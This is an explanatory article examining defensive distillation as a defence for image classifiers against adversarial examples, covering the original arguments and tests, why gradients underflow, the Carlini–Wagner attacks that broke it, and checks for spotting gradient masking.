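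Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature so that small probabilities would affect training. A network might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7. The difference reflects the shape of that 2, but at T = 1 both probabilities are too small to affect the loss. At T = 20 both are large enough to affect it, and they differ by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1,000.

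### The argument from soft labels

An ordinary, or hard, label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The cross-entropy then depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and training keeps pushing that probability towards 1. Papernot and colleagues argue that this makes a network overconfident, and that soft labels avoid the problem because they constrain the outputs for all classes.

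Their example is a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. The first network gives it probabilities of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. With the hard label, the second network's cross-entropy is 0.01 if it predicts 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.51 if it predicts 0.6 and 0.4. With the soft label, the confident prediction has a cross-entropy of 1.85, and the 0.6 and 0.4 prediction has the lowest possible value, 0.67. The second network therefore learns from the soft label that this 7 resembles a 1, which should keep it from overfitting individual training images.

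Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that ideal training would reproduce the first network, because the loss on a soft label is lowest when the second network outputs the same probabilities as the first. They expect the two to differ in practice because training is approximate and uses a limited number of images. This explains why the second network might differ from the first, but not why it should be more robust.

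Papernot and colleagues also appeal to a theorem from learning theory, which states that a training method generalises to new data if it is stable and comes close to the lowest possible training loss. A method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model's loss on any example. They reason that at a suitable temperature, replacing one example hardly changes the soft labels, so distillation is stable. But the theorem requires the loss to be stable, and similar labels do not guarantee that. The theorem also covers only new images from the same source as the training images, whereas an attacker constructs images that this source might never produce. Papernot and colleagues present the argument as an intuition and say they have not strictly proved it.

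### The argument from the softmax derivative

Papernot and colleagues also argue that a high temperature makes the network's output less sensitive to its input. The derivative of the probability of class i with respect to pixel j is

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes and every F is a probability at temperature T. Because of the factor 1/T, and because the softmax divides the logits by T before taking exponentials, they conclude that raising T with the logits held fixed makes every such derivative smaller.

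This is true only once T is high enough. With the logits 10, 6 and 2 again, if brightening a pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the others alone, the derivative of the first probability is 0.018 at T = 1, 0.058 at T = 2 and 0.048 at T = 5. By T = 20 it has fallen to 0.012, below its value at T = 1, and at T = 100 it is 0.002. As T first rises above 1, the probabilities move away from 0 and 1, where the softmax is flat, and this more than offsets the division by T.

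A larger gap in the argument is that the defender sets T back to 1 before using the network, which removes the factor 1/T. Papernot and colleagues reason that changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so the weights should preserve the lower sensitivity that the network acquired during training. They add that "further formal analysis is needed". Carlini and Wagner later measured the logits and found that training at temperature T makes them about T times larger, which cancels the division by T.

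Even a real reduction in the derivative would not necessarily make the network more robust. Dividing all the logits by a positive constant can reduce the derivative, but it leaves every label unchanged, so the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label also stays the same.

### JSMA, the attack in the tests

The evidence came from JSMA, the greedy saliency-map attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had designed it to change as few pixels as possible. Its version for brightening pixels works as follows:

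1. Compute the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel.
2. For each pair of pixels, compute α, the rate at which brightening both raises the output of the target class, and β, the rate at which it raises the sum of all the other outputs.
3. Among the pairs with α above 0 and β below 0, choose the one with the highest saliency score, −α·β.
4. Set both pixels to 1 and exclude them from further changes. Repeat from step 1 until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit.

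The attack uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 but raises the other outputs at 0.1. A second pixel lowers the other outputs at a rate of 6 but lowers the target's at 0.5. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair has α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, for a score of 26.55.

On an undefended MNIST network, JSMA succeeded in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and its successful examples changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels in total.

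A test with human viewers supported this limit. Participants identified the digit correctly in 95.3% of unaltered images and in about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels) changed. Above that, they were correct for 71%.

Papernot and colleagues designed the original JSMA to take its derivatives from the logits because the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which made the saliency scores less accurate. For the distilled networks, however, they used the softmax probabilities, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016).

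This changes the attack considerably, because probabilities always add up to 1 and any gain for the target class is matched by an equal total loss across the others. β therefore equals −α for every pair, and the score is α². The attack picks the two pixels that raise the target's probability fastest, so it depends entirely on the softmax derivatives that distillation should shrink.

### Success rates at different temperatures

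Papernot and colleagues trained one nine-layer network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose 100 images at random and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 112 features. A feature is a pixel in MNIST and a single colour value in CIFAR-10, so the limit was 14.29% of an MNIST image but only 3.6% of a CIFAR-10 image.

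| Temperature in training | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At T = 100, the attack succeeded in 4 of 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of 900 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the number of successes varies by at most nine across temperatures from T = 20 upwards, too little to show which temperature is best. The paper's text gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures, 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at T = 20, but the trend is the same.

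The results at T = 1 suggest that the protection comes from the temperature and not from the use of probabilities as soft labels. A network distilled at T = 1 learns from another network's probabilities, yet the attack still succeeded on it 91% of the time on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded more often than without distillation. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) also reports that distillation at T = 1 has minimal effect on attacks like JSMA. This evidence isn't conclusive, because labels at T = 1 are also less soft than at higher temperatures.

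Papernot and colleagues also tested replacing distillation with fixed soft labels, which assign 0.9 to the correct class and a small equal value to each of the others. JSMA succeeded on 86% of attempts against the MNIST network trained this way. They attribute the difference from distillation to information about similar classes, which the fixed labels lack. But high temperature could equally explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that information.

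The success rates level off at high temperatures. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the probabilities are by then almost equal, so raising T further changes little. On CIFAR-10, the highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. If all ten classes were equally probable, each would have a probability of 0.1.

### Accuracy and confidence

Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Across all temperatures, the largest drops were about 1.3% on MNIST and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. However, the MNIST drop at T = 20 nearly doubled the error rate, from 0.49% to 0.95%.

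The confidence figures fit poorly with the claim that soft labels prevent overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues averaged the CIFAR-10 network's confidence in its predictions, counting every misclassified image as zero. The average rose from 71.85% after distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the T = 20 network classified 81.39% of images correctly, it must have given the correct class an average probability of about 99.6% on those images. The paper treats this higher confidence as a benefit.

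### Smaller gradients

Papernot and colleagues tested whether distillation makes a network less sensitive by measuring the average size of the gradients that the attack uses, for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, this average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. After distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They conclude that distillation can shrink gradients by a factor of more than 10³⁰ and that the network has become smoother around these images.

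The derivative argument doesn't explain a reduction this large, since 1/T is only 1/100 at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues also used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds to zero below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Many of the smallest gradients may therefore have been rounded to zero, and a gradient of zero doesn't indicate how far away the decision boundary is.

### The number of features an attacker must change

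Papernot and colleagues define robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, the quantity a minimum-norm attack estimates. They estimated it with JSMA on all 10,000 test images in each dataset. For each image, they used the target class that required changing the fewest features.

On MNIST, the estimate rose from 1.55% of the pixels without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, or from about 12 pixels to about 110. The highest reported figure was 14.08%. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.39% of the colour values to 2.56% at T = 50, or from about 12 values to 79. The paper gives these increases as 790% for MNIST at T = 20 and 556% for CIFAR-10.

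The distilled MNIST figures probably reflect the attack's limit of 112 pixels more than the network itself. When Papernot and colleagues averaged over all attempts in their JSMA paper, they counted each failed search at the maximum. If they did so here too, an average of 110 means that nearly every search failed. The true minimum for an image whose search failed is unknown, and could be 10 pixels or 300.

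### The fast gradient sign method

The 2015 tests covered only one attack. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported results for a second, the fast gradient sign method, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, using the same network design and temperatures from 1 to 100. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% at T = 100. They reported no results for CIFAR-10.

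This result extends the evidence from L0 to L∞ distance and is based on far more images. But this single-step attack isn't designed to find the smallest perturbation. Because it uses only the sign of the gradient, smaller gradients alone can't explain why it succeeded less often. Either distillation changed the signs, or the gradients had rounded to zero.

### What the tests assumed about the attacker

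The 2015 study by Papernot and colleagues assumes a strong attacker, who has the trained network's architecture and weights or can train a substitute that imitates it. In the tests, however, this attacker ran an existing attack without trying to adapt it to distillation. Switching the attack from logits to probabilities made it more dependent on the gradients that distillation suppresses.

Papernot and colleagues did not test an adapted attack because they considered the existing attacks "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model" and thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing about the defence. The results for JSMA don't support this description. JSMA never reverses a change, and on undefended MNIST networks with random targets it needed about three times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. Carlini and Wagner, who broke the defence in July 2016 with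 a modified JSMA, point out that stopping a suboptimal attack does not mean a defence will stop others. They advise designers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that the defence might be vulnerable to L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method or genetic algorithms, but suggests that distillation would probably help against these too. In its experiments, JSMA on probabilities rarely reached its target within 112 changes. In the 2016 report, one gradient-sign step of 0.3 rarely changed the label. Neither result shows whether the network's closest adversarial examples are far away or its gradients no longer lead to them.

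Papernot and colleagues justify their strong attacker by noting that adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. They could easily have also tested the distilled network on examples crafted on the undistilled one, where JSMA succeeded 96% of the time on MNIST. This test needs no gradients from the distilled network.

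## Why earlier attacks failed on distilled networks, and which attacks succeeded

Defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks mainly by making a network's logits so large that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero. But adversarial examples still existed close to the original images. In two papers from 2016, Carlini and Wagner first repaired JSMA so that it succeeded on 96.4% of attempts, then reached 100% with three attacks of their own.

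### Why the logits grow

Training at temperature T divides the logits by T before the softmax. To give the correct class a probability of 0.99 against a single rival, the divided logits must differ by about 4.6, so the original logits must differ by about 4.6 at T = 1 and 460 at T = 100. Training with cross-entropy pushes the network toward the same confidence at any temperature, so training at T makes the logits about T times larger. When the defender sets the temperature back to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided.

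Carlini and Wagner confirmed this by measuring the mean L1 norm of the logits, which was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100, an 83-fold increase. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30 on a network that distinguished two MNIST digits.

Katzir and Elovici also tested whether the soft labels were necessary. They trained a single network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy and resistance to attacks matched those of a network trained with the full two-stage procedure. The high temperature alone was therefore enough to produce the effect, as the weak results for distillation at T = 1 had already suggested.

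### When a probability becomes zero

With two classes and a large margin m, the probability of the wrong class is about e⁻ᵐ. A margin of 10 gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which a computer can store. If distillation at T = 100 raises the margin to 1,000, the probability falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. This is called underflow, and it happens for any margin above about 104. In 64-bit arithmetic the threshold is about 745, so a margin of 1,000 would still underflow.

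A margin of 1,000 may be higher than a typical distilled network produces. A margin can't exceed the L1 norm of the logits, so if 482 is the sum of the absolute values of all ten logits, the average margin is at most 482. But the ordinary network's figure of 5.8 looks too small to be such a sum, because the average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ that Carlini and Wagner measured on ordinary networks corresponds to a margin of about 14. Either way, a margin of a few hundred is enough to cause underflow.

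### Which gradients vanish

Katzir and Elovici derive the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit. It is Fᵢ − yᵢ, where Fᵢ is the probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the class whose loss the attack uses and 0 for the others. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (Fᵢ − yᵢ)·∇ₓZᵢ

Suppose a distilled network gives a logit of 1,000 to the correct class A, 0 to the attacker's target class B, and −500 to a third class C. The stored probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. The table shows how strongly different quantities respond to each logit.

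| Quantity | Slope for A | Slope for B | Slope for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untargeted cross-entropy (loss for A) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy (loss for B), computed from the logits | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| f6, the hinge on the logit margin | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An attack that follows either of the first two quantities gets no direction to move in, but one that follows either of the last two lowers the logit of A and raises the logit of B, just as it would on an ordinary network.

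The targeted loss keeps its slope because it contains a logarithm. The slope of log F_B is the slope of F_B divided by F_B, and the two tiny numbers cancel. The loss for B can also be written as log Σᵢ exp(Zᵢ) − Z_B. When one logit, Z_A, is far above the rest, the first term is almost exactly Z_A, so the loss is nearly Z_A − Z_B. Before the image crosses the boundary, targeted cross-entropy on a distilled network is therefore nearly the same as f6, the function Carlini and Wagner designed for their attack.

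The cancellation works only if the software computes the loss directly from the logits. If it first computes F_B and stores the result as zero, the logarithm is infinite and the gradient is unusable. This explains how the L-BFGS attack could fail on distilled networks even though it uses a targeted loss. Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the vanishing gradient of the probabilities, and report that L-BFGS works again with f6. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also makes the attack work.

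They give the same explanation for DeepFool's failure, but it applies only if DeepFool uses the probabilities. When DeepFool uses the logits, their size cancels out of the step, as it does in FAB.

### Rounding before underflow, and a more general repair

Smaller margins can also give the gradient the wrong direction without making it zero. Once the margin exceeds about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class, A, to exactly 1. The term F_A − 1 becomes zero, but F_B, the probability of B, is still large enough to store. An untargeted attack then follows F_B·∇Z_B instead of F_B·(∇Z_B − ∇Z_A), so it pushes the image towards B but no longer away from A.

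Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify underflow and rounding as the two main sources of error in cross-entropy attacks generally. To reduce these errors, they divide each image's logits by its margin and multiply them by a constant t, treating the margin as a fixed number when computing the gradient. With t = 1, images with margins of 40 and 1,000 both end up with a margin of 1, whereas dividing their logits by T = 100 would give margins of 0.4 and 10.

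Choosing the constant t involves a trade-off, because a large t brings back the tiny probabilities and a small t shrinks the whole gradient. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is greatest at t ≈ 1.28. This maximum is less than 4% above the value at t = 1, which an earlier version of the method used without theoretical justification. The gain can be larger with more classes. Yu and colleagues report that attacks with their loss outperform those with cross-entropy, the C&W hinge and the difference-of-logits ratio on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

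### Simple targeted attacks

If the analysis above is correct, a simple targeted attack should break defensive distillation when its software computes the loss stably. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that such an attack worked on networks distilled at T = 50. They used MNIST, notMNIST (images of letters) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and compared the fast gradient sign method with its targeted version, which takes one step towards a chosen class.

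On MNIST and notMNIST, the untargeted attack usually returned the original image unchanged because its gradient had underflowed to zero. The targeted attack did not have this problem, and distilled networks were about as vulnerable to it as undistilled ones. On SVHN, even the untargeted attack produced successful adversarial examples.

The average size of the gradient would not have shown this pattern. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's SVHN test, the untargeted gradient vanished for most images but was so large for the rest that the distilled network had the highest average of the networks compared. Judging by the formula for the slope, the large gradients may come from images that the network confidently misclassifies. For these images, the probability of the correct class is near 0, so the slope for that class is close to −1, and the enlarged logits make the pixel gradient larger too.

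Katzir and Elovici got similar results on their two-digit network at T = 30. Distillation stopped the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and JSMA, but not the targeted versions of the two gradient-sign attacks or the C&W attack. The difference between the targeted and untargeted gradient-sign attacks surprised them, because in a two-class problem any misclassification reaches the only possible target.

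In exact arithmetic, the two single-step attacks would be identical on this network. The untargeted attack moves along F_B·(∇Z_B − ∇Z_A) and the targeted one along F_A·(∇Z_B − ∇Z_A). Both attacks use only the sign at each pixel, which is the same for these two expressions. The untargeted attack fails only because the computer rounds F_B to zero.

Katzir and Elovici therefore overstate their result when they claim to have proved that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks. Their proof covers only attacks that use cross-entropy on logits that have not been divided by the distillation temperature. An untargeted attack can avoid the problem by using the logit margin instead.

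They also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without preventing the network from learning, because these attacks use the same strong gradient as training. But a strong gradient with respect to the logits doesn't determine how far the image must move to change its label. That distance also depends on how the logits respond to the pixels, which training can alter. For example, the adversarially trained network in the exact searches by Carlini and colleagues had larger minimum perturbations on average and still learned to classify digits.

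### The gradient-sign result that remains unexplained

Dividing the logits by T had fixed the L-BFGS attack, so Carlini and Wagner expected it to fix the fast gradient sign method too. The method still failed, and they write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon". They cite a report by Papernot and McDaniel here, but that report describes only the method without the division.

In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner compared a step in the direction of the gradient's sign with steps in random directions. On ordinary networks, the gradient step often performed 10 standard deviations better than the average random step. On a distilled network, with the division, it was only 1 standard deviation better. The gradient was no longer zero, but its sign at the original image poorly predicted the effect of one large step.

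This seems to conflict with the success of the targeted single-step attack in the later studies, but the experiments differ. Carlini and Wagner used T = 100 and ten classes, Katzir and Elovici used T = 30 and two classes, and Ross and Doshi-Velez used T = 50 and counted any loss of accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's version had to reach one chosen class, which is hard for a single step even without a defence. On their ordinary MNIST network, it reached a random target on only 42% of images.

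The repaired L-BFGS attack may have succeeded because it recomputes the gradient as the image changes. If the gradient's direction changes quickly near the original image, an attack can follow it with many small steps but not with one large step. None of the three studies tested this explanation directly.

### Why JSMA on logits also failed

Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on the softmax probabilities when they tested distillation. On a saturated network, the derivative of the target class's probability is zero for every pixel. JSMA only selects pixels for which this derivative is positive, so it finds none and stops.

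The original version of JSMA uses the logits, whose gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner argue that it fails on distilled networks because it treats a change in any logit as equally important. Suppose the logits are 10 for the original class, 6 for the target and −100 for a third class, and that changing one pixel would lower the original class's logit by 3, raise the target's by 5 and raise the third class's by 15. The new logits would be 7, 11 and −85, so the network would output the target label. But JSMA requires the sum of the non-target logits to fall, and here the sum rises by 12. JSMA therefore rejects the pixel because of a class whose probability is practically zero before and after the change.

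Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits T times larger. Larger logits alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies all of JSMA's derivatives by 100, leaving their signs and the ranking of the pixels unchanged. If JSMA on logits succeeds on an ordinary network and fails on a distilled one, distillation must also have changed how the logits change relative to each other. For example, the logits of very unlikely classes may vary more from pixel to pixel. Carlini and Wagner suggest something similar in their later paper, but give no measurements to test it.

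JSMA's failure also depends on how many pixels it is allowed to change. Ross and Doshi-Velez let it change up to 25% of an MNIST image, or 196 pixels, while Papernot and colleagues had allowed 112. In the examples Ross and Doshi-Velez show, which start from a 0 and a 1, every attack changed the prediction of the network distilled at T = 50.

### The first successful attack

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with three changes to JSMA:

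1. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and took the gradients of the resulting probabilities.
2. They replaced the saliency score −α·β with α − β, where α is the rate at which the target's output rises and β is the rate for all the other outputs together.
3. They chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made the search far cheaper without lowering its success rate.

Dividing by T was the essential change. With probabilities, the old score reduces to α² and the new one to 2α, so both give the same ranking when α is positive. Carlini and Wagner report slightly better results with the new score. This may be partly because the computer can round the square of a small derivative to zero.

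On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified JSMA produced the target class in 96.4% of attempts and changed an average of 36.4 of the image's 784 pixels, or 4.6% (Carlini and Wagner give 4.7% because they count 768 pixels). The original JSMA did about as well on undefended networks but almost always failed on Papernot and colleagues' network distilled at T = 100.

On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. Although the attack did better on the distilled network, Carlini and Wagner don't conclude that the distilled network is easier to attack, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. They also report that the attack worked at every other temperature they tried between 1 and 100.

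### The C&W attacks on distilled networks

The C&W attacks do not need to be adapted for distillation, because their misclassification term uses the difference between two logits. Enlarged logits change the best value of the penalty constant c, but the attacks already search for that value. Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at temperature T = 100, which Papernot and colleagues had found most effective. All three attacks succeeded for every target. The table compares the average distances with those for ordinary networks of the same design.

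| Distance and target class | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, easiest | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| L0, random | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L0, hardest | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |
| L2, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| L2, random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2, hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L∞, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0092 | 0.002 |
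| L∞, random | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L∞, hardest | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The L0 results contradict the main claim for the defence. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation at T = 20 raised the number of pixels an attacker must change on MNIST from about 12 to about 110, for the easiest target class. With the C&W attack at T = 100, the number rises from 8.5 to 10. On CIFAR-10, they had estimated a rise from 12 to 79 colour values at T = 50, but the C&W attack needed 7.4 pixels with distillation and 5.9 without it.

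Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value". This is fair for L0 distance, and for L∞ distance on MNIST, where distillation increased the average distance by 8% to 25%. It is too strong for CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the average L2 distance by 82%, from 0.33 to 0.60, and the average L∞ distance by 77%, with random targets. They also say their L∞ attack performs "approximately equally" on distilled and undistilled networks, which is true only on MNIST.

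The larger CIFAR-10 perturbations are still small. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 2.8 grey levels, compared with 1.5 for a distance of 0.33. The defence may therefore have made the attacker's task somewhat harder without making the network secure. The distances are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that would succeed, so some of the increase could come from a search that works less well on distilled networks. Some could also come from ordinary variation between trained networks.

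The figure of 0.002 for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets is almost certainly a misprint. If it were correct, distillation would have made the network more than four times easier to attack here, although every other entry in the table rose. The figure is also too small for valid images. Carlini and Wagner round each image to 256 levels, so any change has an L∞ distance of at least 0.0039. If the distilled network was about 80% accurate, like the ordinary one, only a fifth of the images would need no change, and the average would be at least about 0.003.

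In the first version of the paper, distillation raised the average distance for random targets on MNIST by about 20% for L2 and 40% for L0, and more than doubled it for L∞, from 0.14 to 0.34. Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation had added "at least some security". In the later version, the L∞ distance on the distilled network was 0.18. They had changed the network's design in the meantime, so a better attack may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, the first L∞ result made the defence look much stronger than the later figures support.

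*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides an independent check using the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner. Its attack minimises the C&W logit hinge within a fixed L∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached 100% success on ordinary networks with a budget of 7 on the 0 to 255 scale. On distilled networks, it needed about 9 to 10 for nearly complete success over a wide range of temperatures. This also suggests that distillation modestly increases robustness on CIFAR-10, although a budget that works for almost every image is not comparable with an average distance.

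### Does a higher temperature increase robustness?

Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each with their own implementation of JSMA and with their L2 attack. As in the original tests, JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose. For the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to adversarial examples was −0.05, practically zero.

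The L2 distances did not grow with temperature, as they should have if a higher temperature had moved the decision boundary away from the images. This is the clearest evidence that the earlier success rates reflected JSMA's weakness rather than the network's robustness.

If distances don't depend on temperature, the 25% increase in L2 distance on MNIST must come from something common to networks distilled at every temperature, such as the soft labels, or from chance differences in training. The larger increase on CIFAR-10 may still depend on temperature, because Carlini and Wagner report the temperature test only for MNIST.

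### Adversarial examples from another network

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by crafting adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner argue that a robust defence must stop such transfer, since otherwise an attacker could always craft the examples on a network that is easier to attack.

An adversarial example that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may not fool a second network, whose boundary is slightly different. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the confidence parameter κ, which requires the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ. To get a baseline, they trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, crafted examples on one and tested them on the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near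 100%.

They repeated the test with a second network distilled at T = 100. The examples transferred again, but the success rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. The distilled network's larger logits do not explain the difference, because κ applies to the logits of the first, ordinary network. The distilled network may have been slightly more robust, or its decision boundaries may have differed more from those of the first network.

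A higher κ also means a larger perturbation, so complete transfer at κ = 40 doesn't show the smallest change that fools the distilled network. The direct C&W attacks estimate that change. The transfer test is useful because it works even when a defence blocks every gradient.

In another transfer test, Ross and Doshi-Velez used the fast gradient sign method to craft examples against several other networks, and found that distilled networks resisted them no better than undefended ones and often did worse. Katzir and Elovici describe a black-box attack in which Papernot and colleagues trained an undistilled substitute, attacked it with the same method, and fooled a distilled network with most of the resulting examples. Distillation had removed the gradient that an attacker would follow from the original image, but it had not corrected the network's labels for images further along that path.

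Liu and colleagues also transferred examples between networks distilled at different temperatures. They wanted an attack that needs only the output probabilities, not the logits. In exact arithmetic, the C&W hinge has the same value with log-probabilities as with logits, so it should work unchanged. But on distilled networks, the target class's probability was often stored as zero, and its logarithm made the initial loss infinite.

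Liu and colleagues added a small constant to every probability and added random noise to the image before each step. At T = 5, the attack's success rate was about 20% without the noise and over 85% with noise of standard deviation 0.4. They say the noise helps the image past a barrier around its original class. A simpler explanation is that noise lowers the network's confidence, so fewer probabilities round to zero. They call the attack black-box because it uses no logits, although its Adam steps still need gradients.

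At T = 100, the same attack succeeded only about 35% of the time. Examples crafted on the network distilled at T = 5 succeeded far more often, and fooled networks distilled at much higher temperatures almost as often as they fooled the T = 5 network.

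## Checking whether a defence resists or the attack has failed

When an attack finds no adversarial example, either none exists within the permitted distance or one exists and the attack missed it. A common reason for missing one is gradient masking, where small adversarial perturbations still exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. An evaluator can often detect masking by running the attack on a case where the correct result is known, or by comparing it with an attack that should be weaker.

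The cheapest checks come first:

1. The gradient of the loss is not zero. If it is, the attack has no direction to follow.
2. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the result. If it does, the size of the logits is limiting the attack.
3. With an unlimited perturbation, the attack succeeds on every image. If it doesn't, the search is getting stuck.
4. More steps do not weaken the attack. If they do, the attack is discarding good images or following unreliable gradients.
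5. An iterative attack succeeds at least as often as a single-step one. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck in a local optimum.
6. Transferred and gradient-free attacks do not beat the white-box attack. If they do, the white-box gradients are misleading.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five signs of masking, including checks 3, 5 and 6. The other two are that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and that a much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tests the gradients first, on a small sample of images, because a full attack without usable gradients would waste computation.

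### Gradients that are zero or unusable

Pintor and colleagues flag an image if its gradient is zero or if computing the gradient causes an error. The evaluator should check images individually, because a few large gradients can raise the average even when many are zero, as happened with distilled networks on SVHN.

A harmless-looking line of code can make an attack fail. Mathematically, log(exp(y)) equals y and its derivative is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(100) is too large to store, so the software returns infinity and the gradient becomes unusable. Removing the two operations leaves the classifier unchanged and restores the gradient.

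Even a non-zero gradient can be a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues compute the loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 and flag the image if the loss changes by at least 10% on average. If the loss is 2.0 at the image and either 1.7 or 2.3 at the nearby points, the average change is 15%. The zero-gradient test has to come first, because the cross-entropy of a saturated network can round to zero, and computing the relative change would then mean dividing by zero.

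The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to produce such gradients. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image alter which units remain active and make the loss jump. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 13.1% to zero.

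### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no label, so it cannot change a network's robustness. It can still stop an attack that uses cross-entropy. Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which they use in AutoAttack and describe in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). For an image with correct class y, the loss is

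DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attack tries to raise this value, which becomes positive once the label is wrong.

Suppose the logits are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 1,000, 600 and 200. The loss is then −400/800, which is still −0.5 because the factor of 100 cancels.

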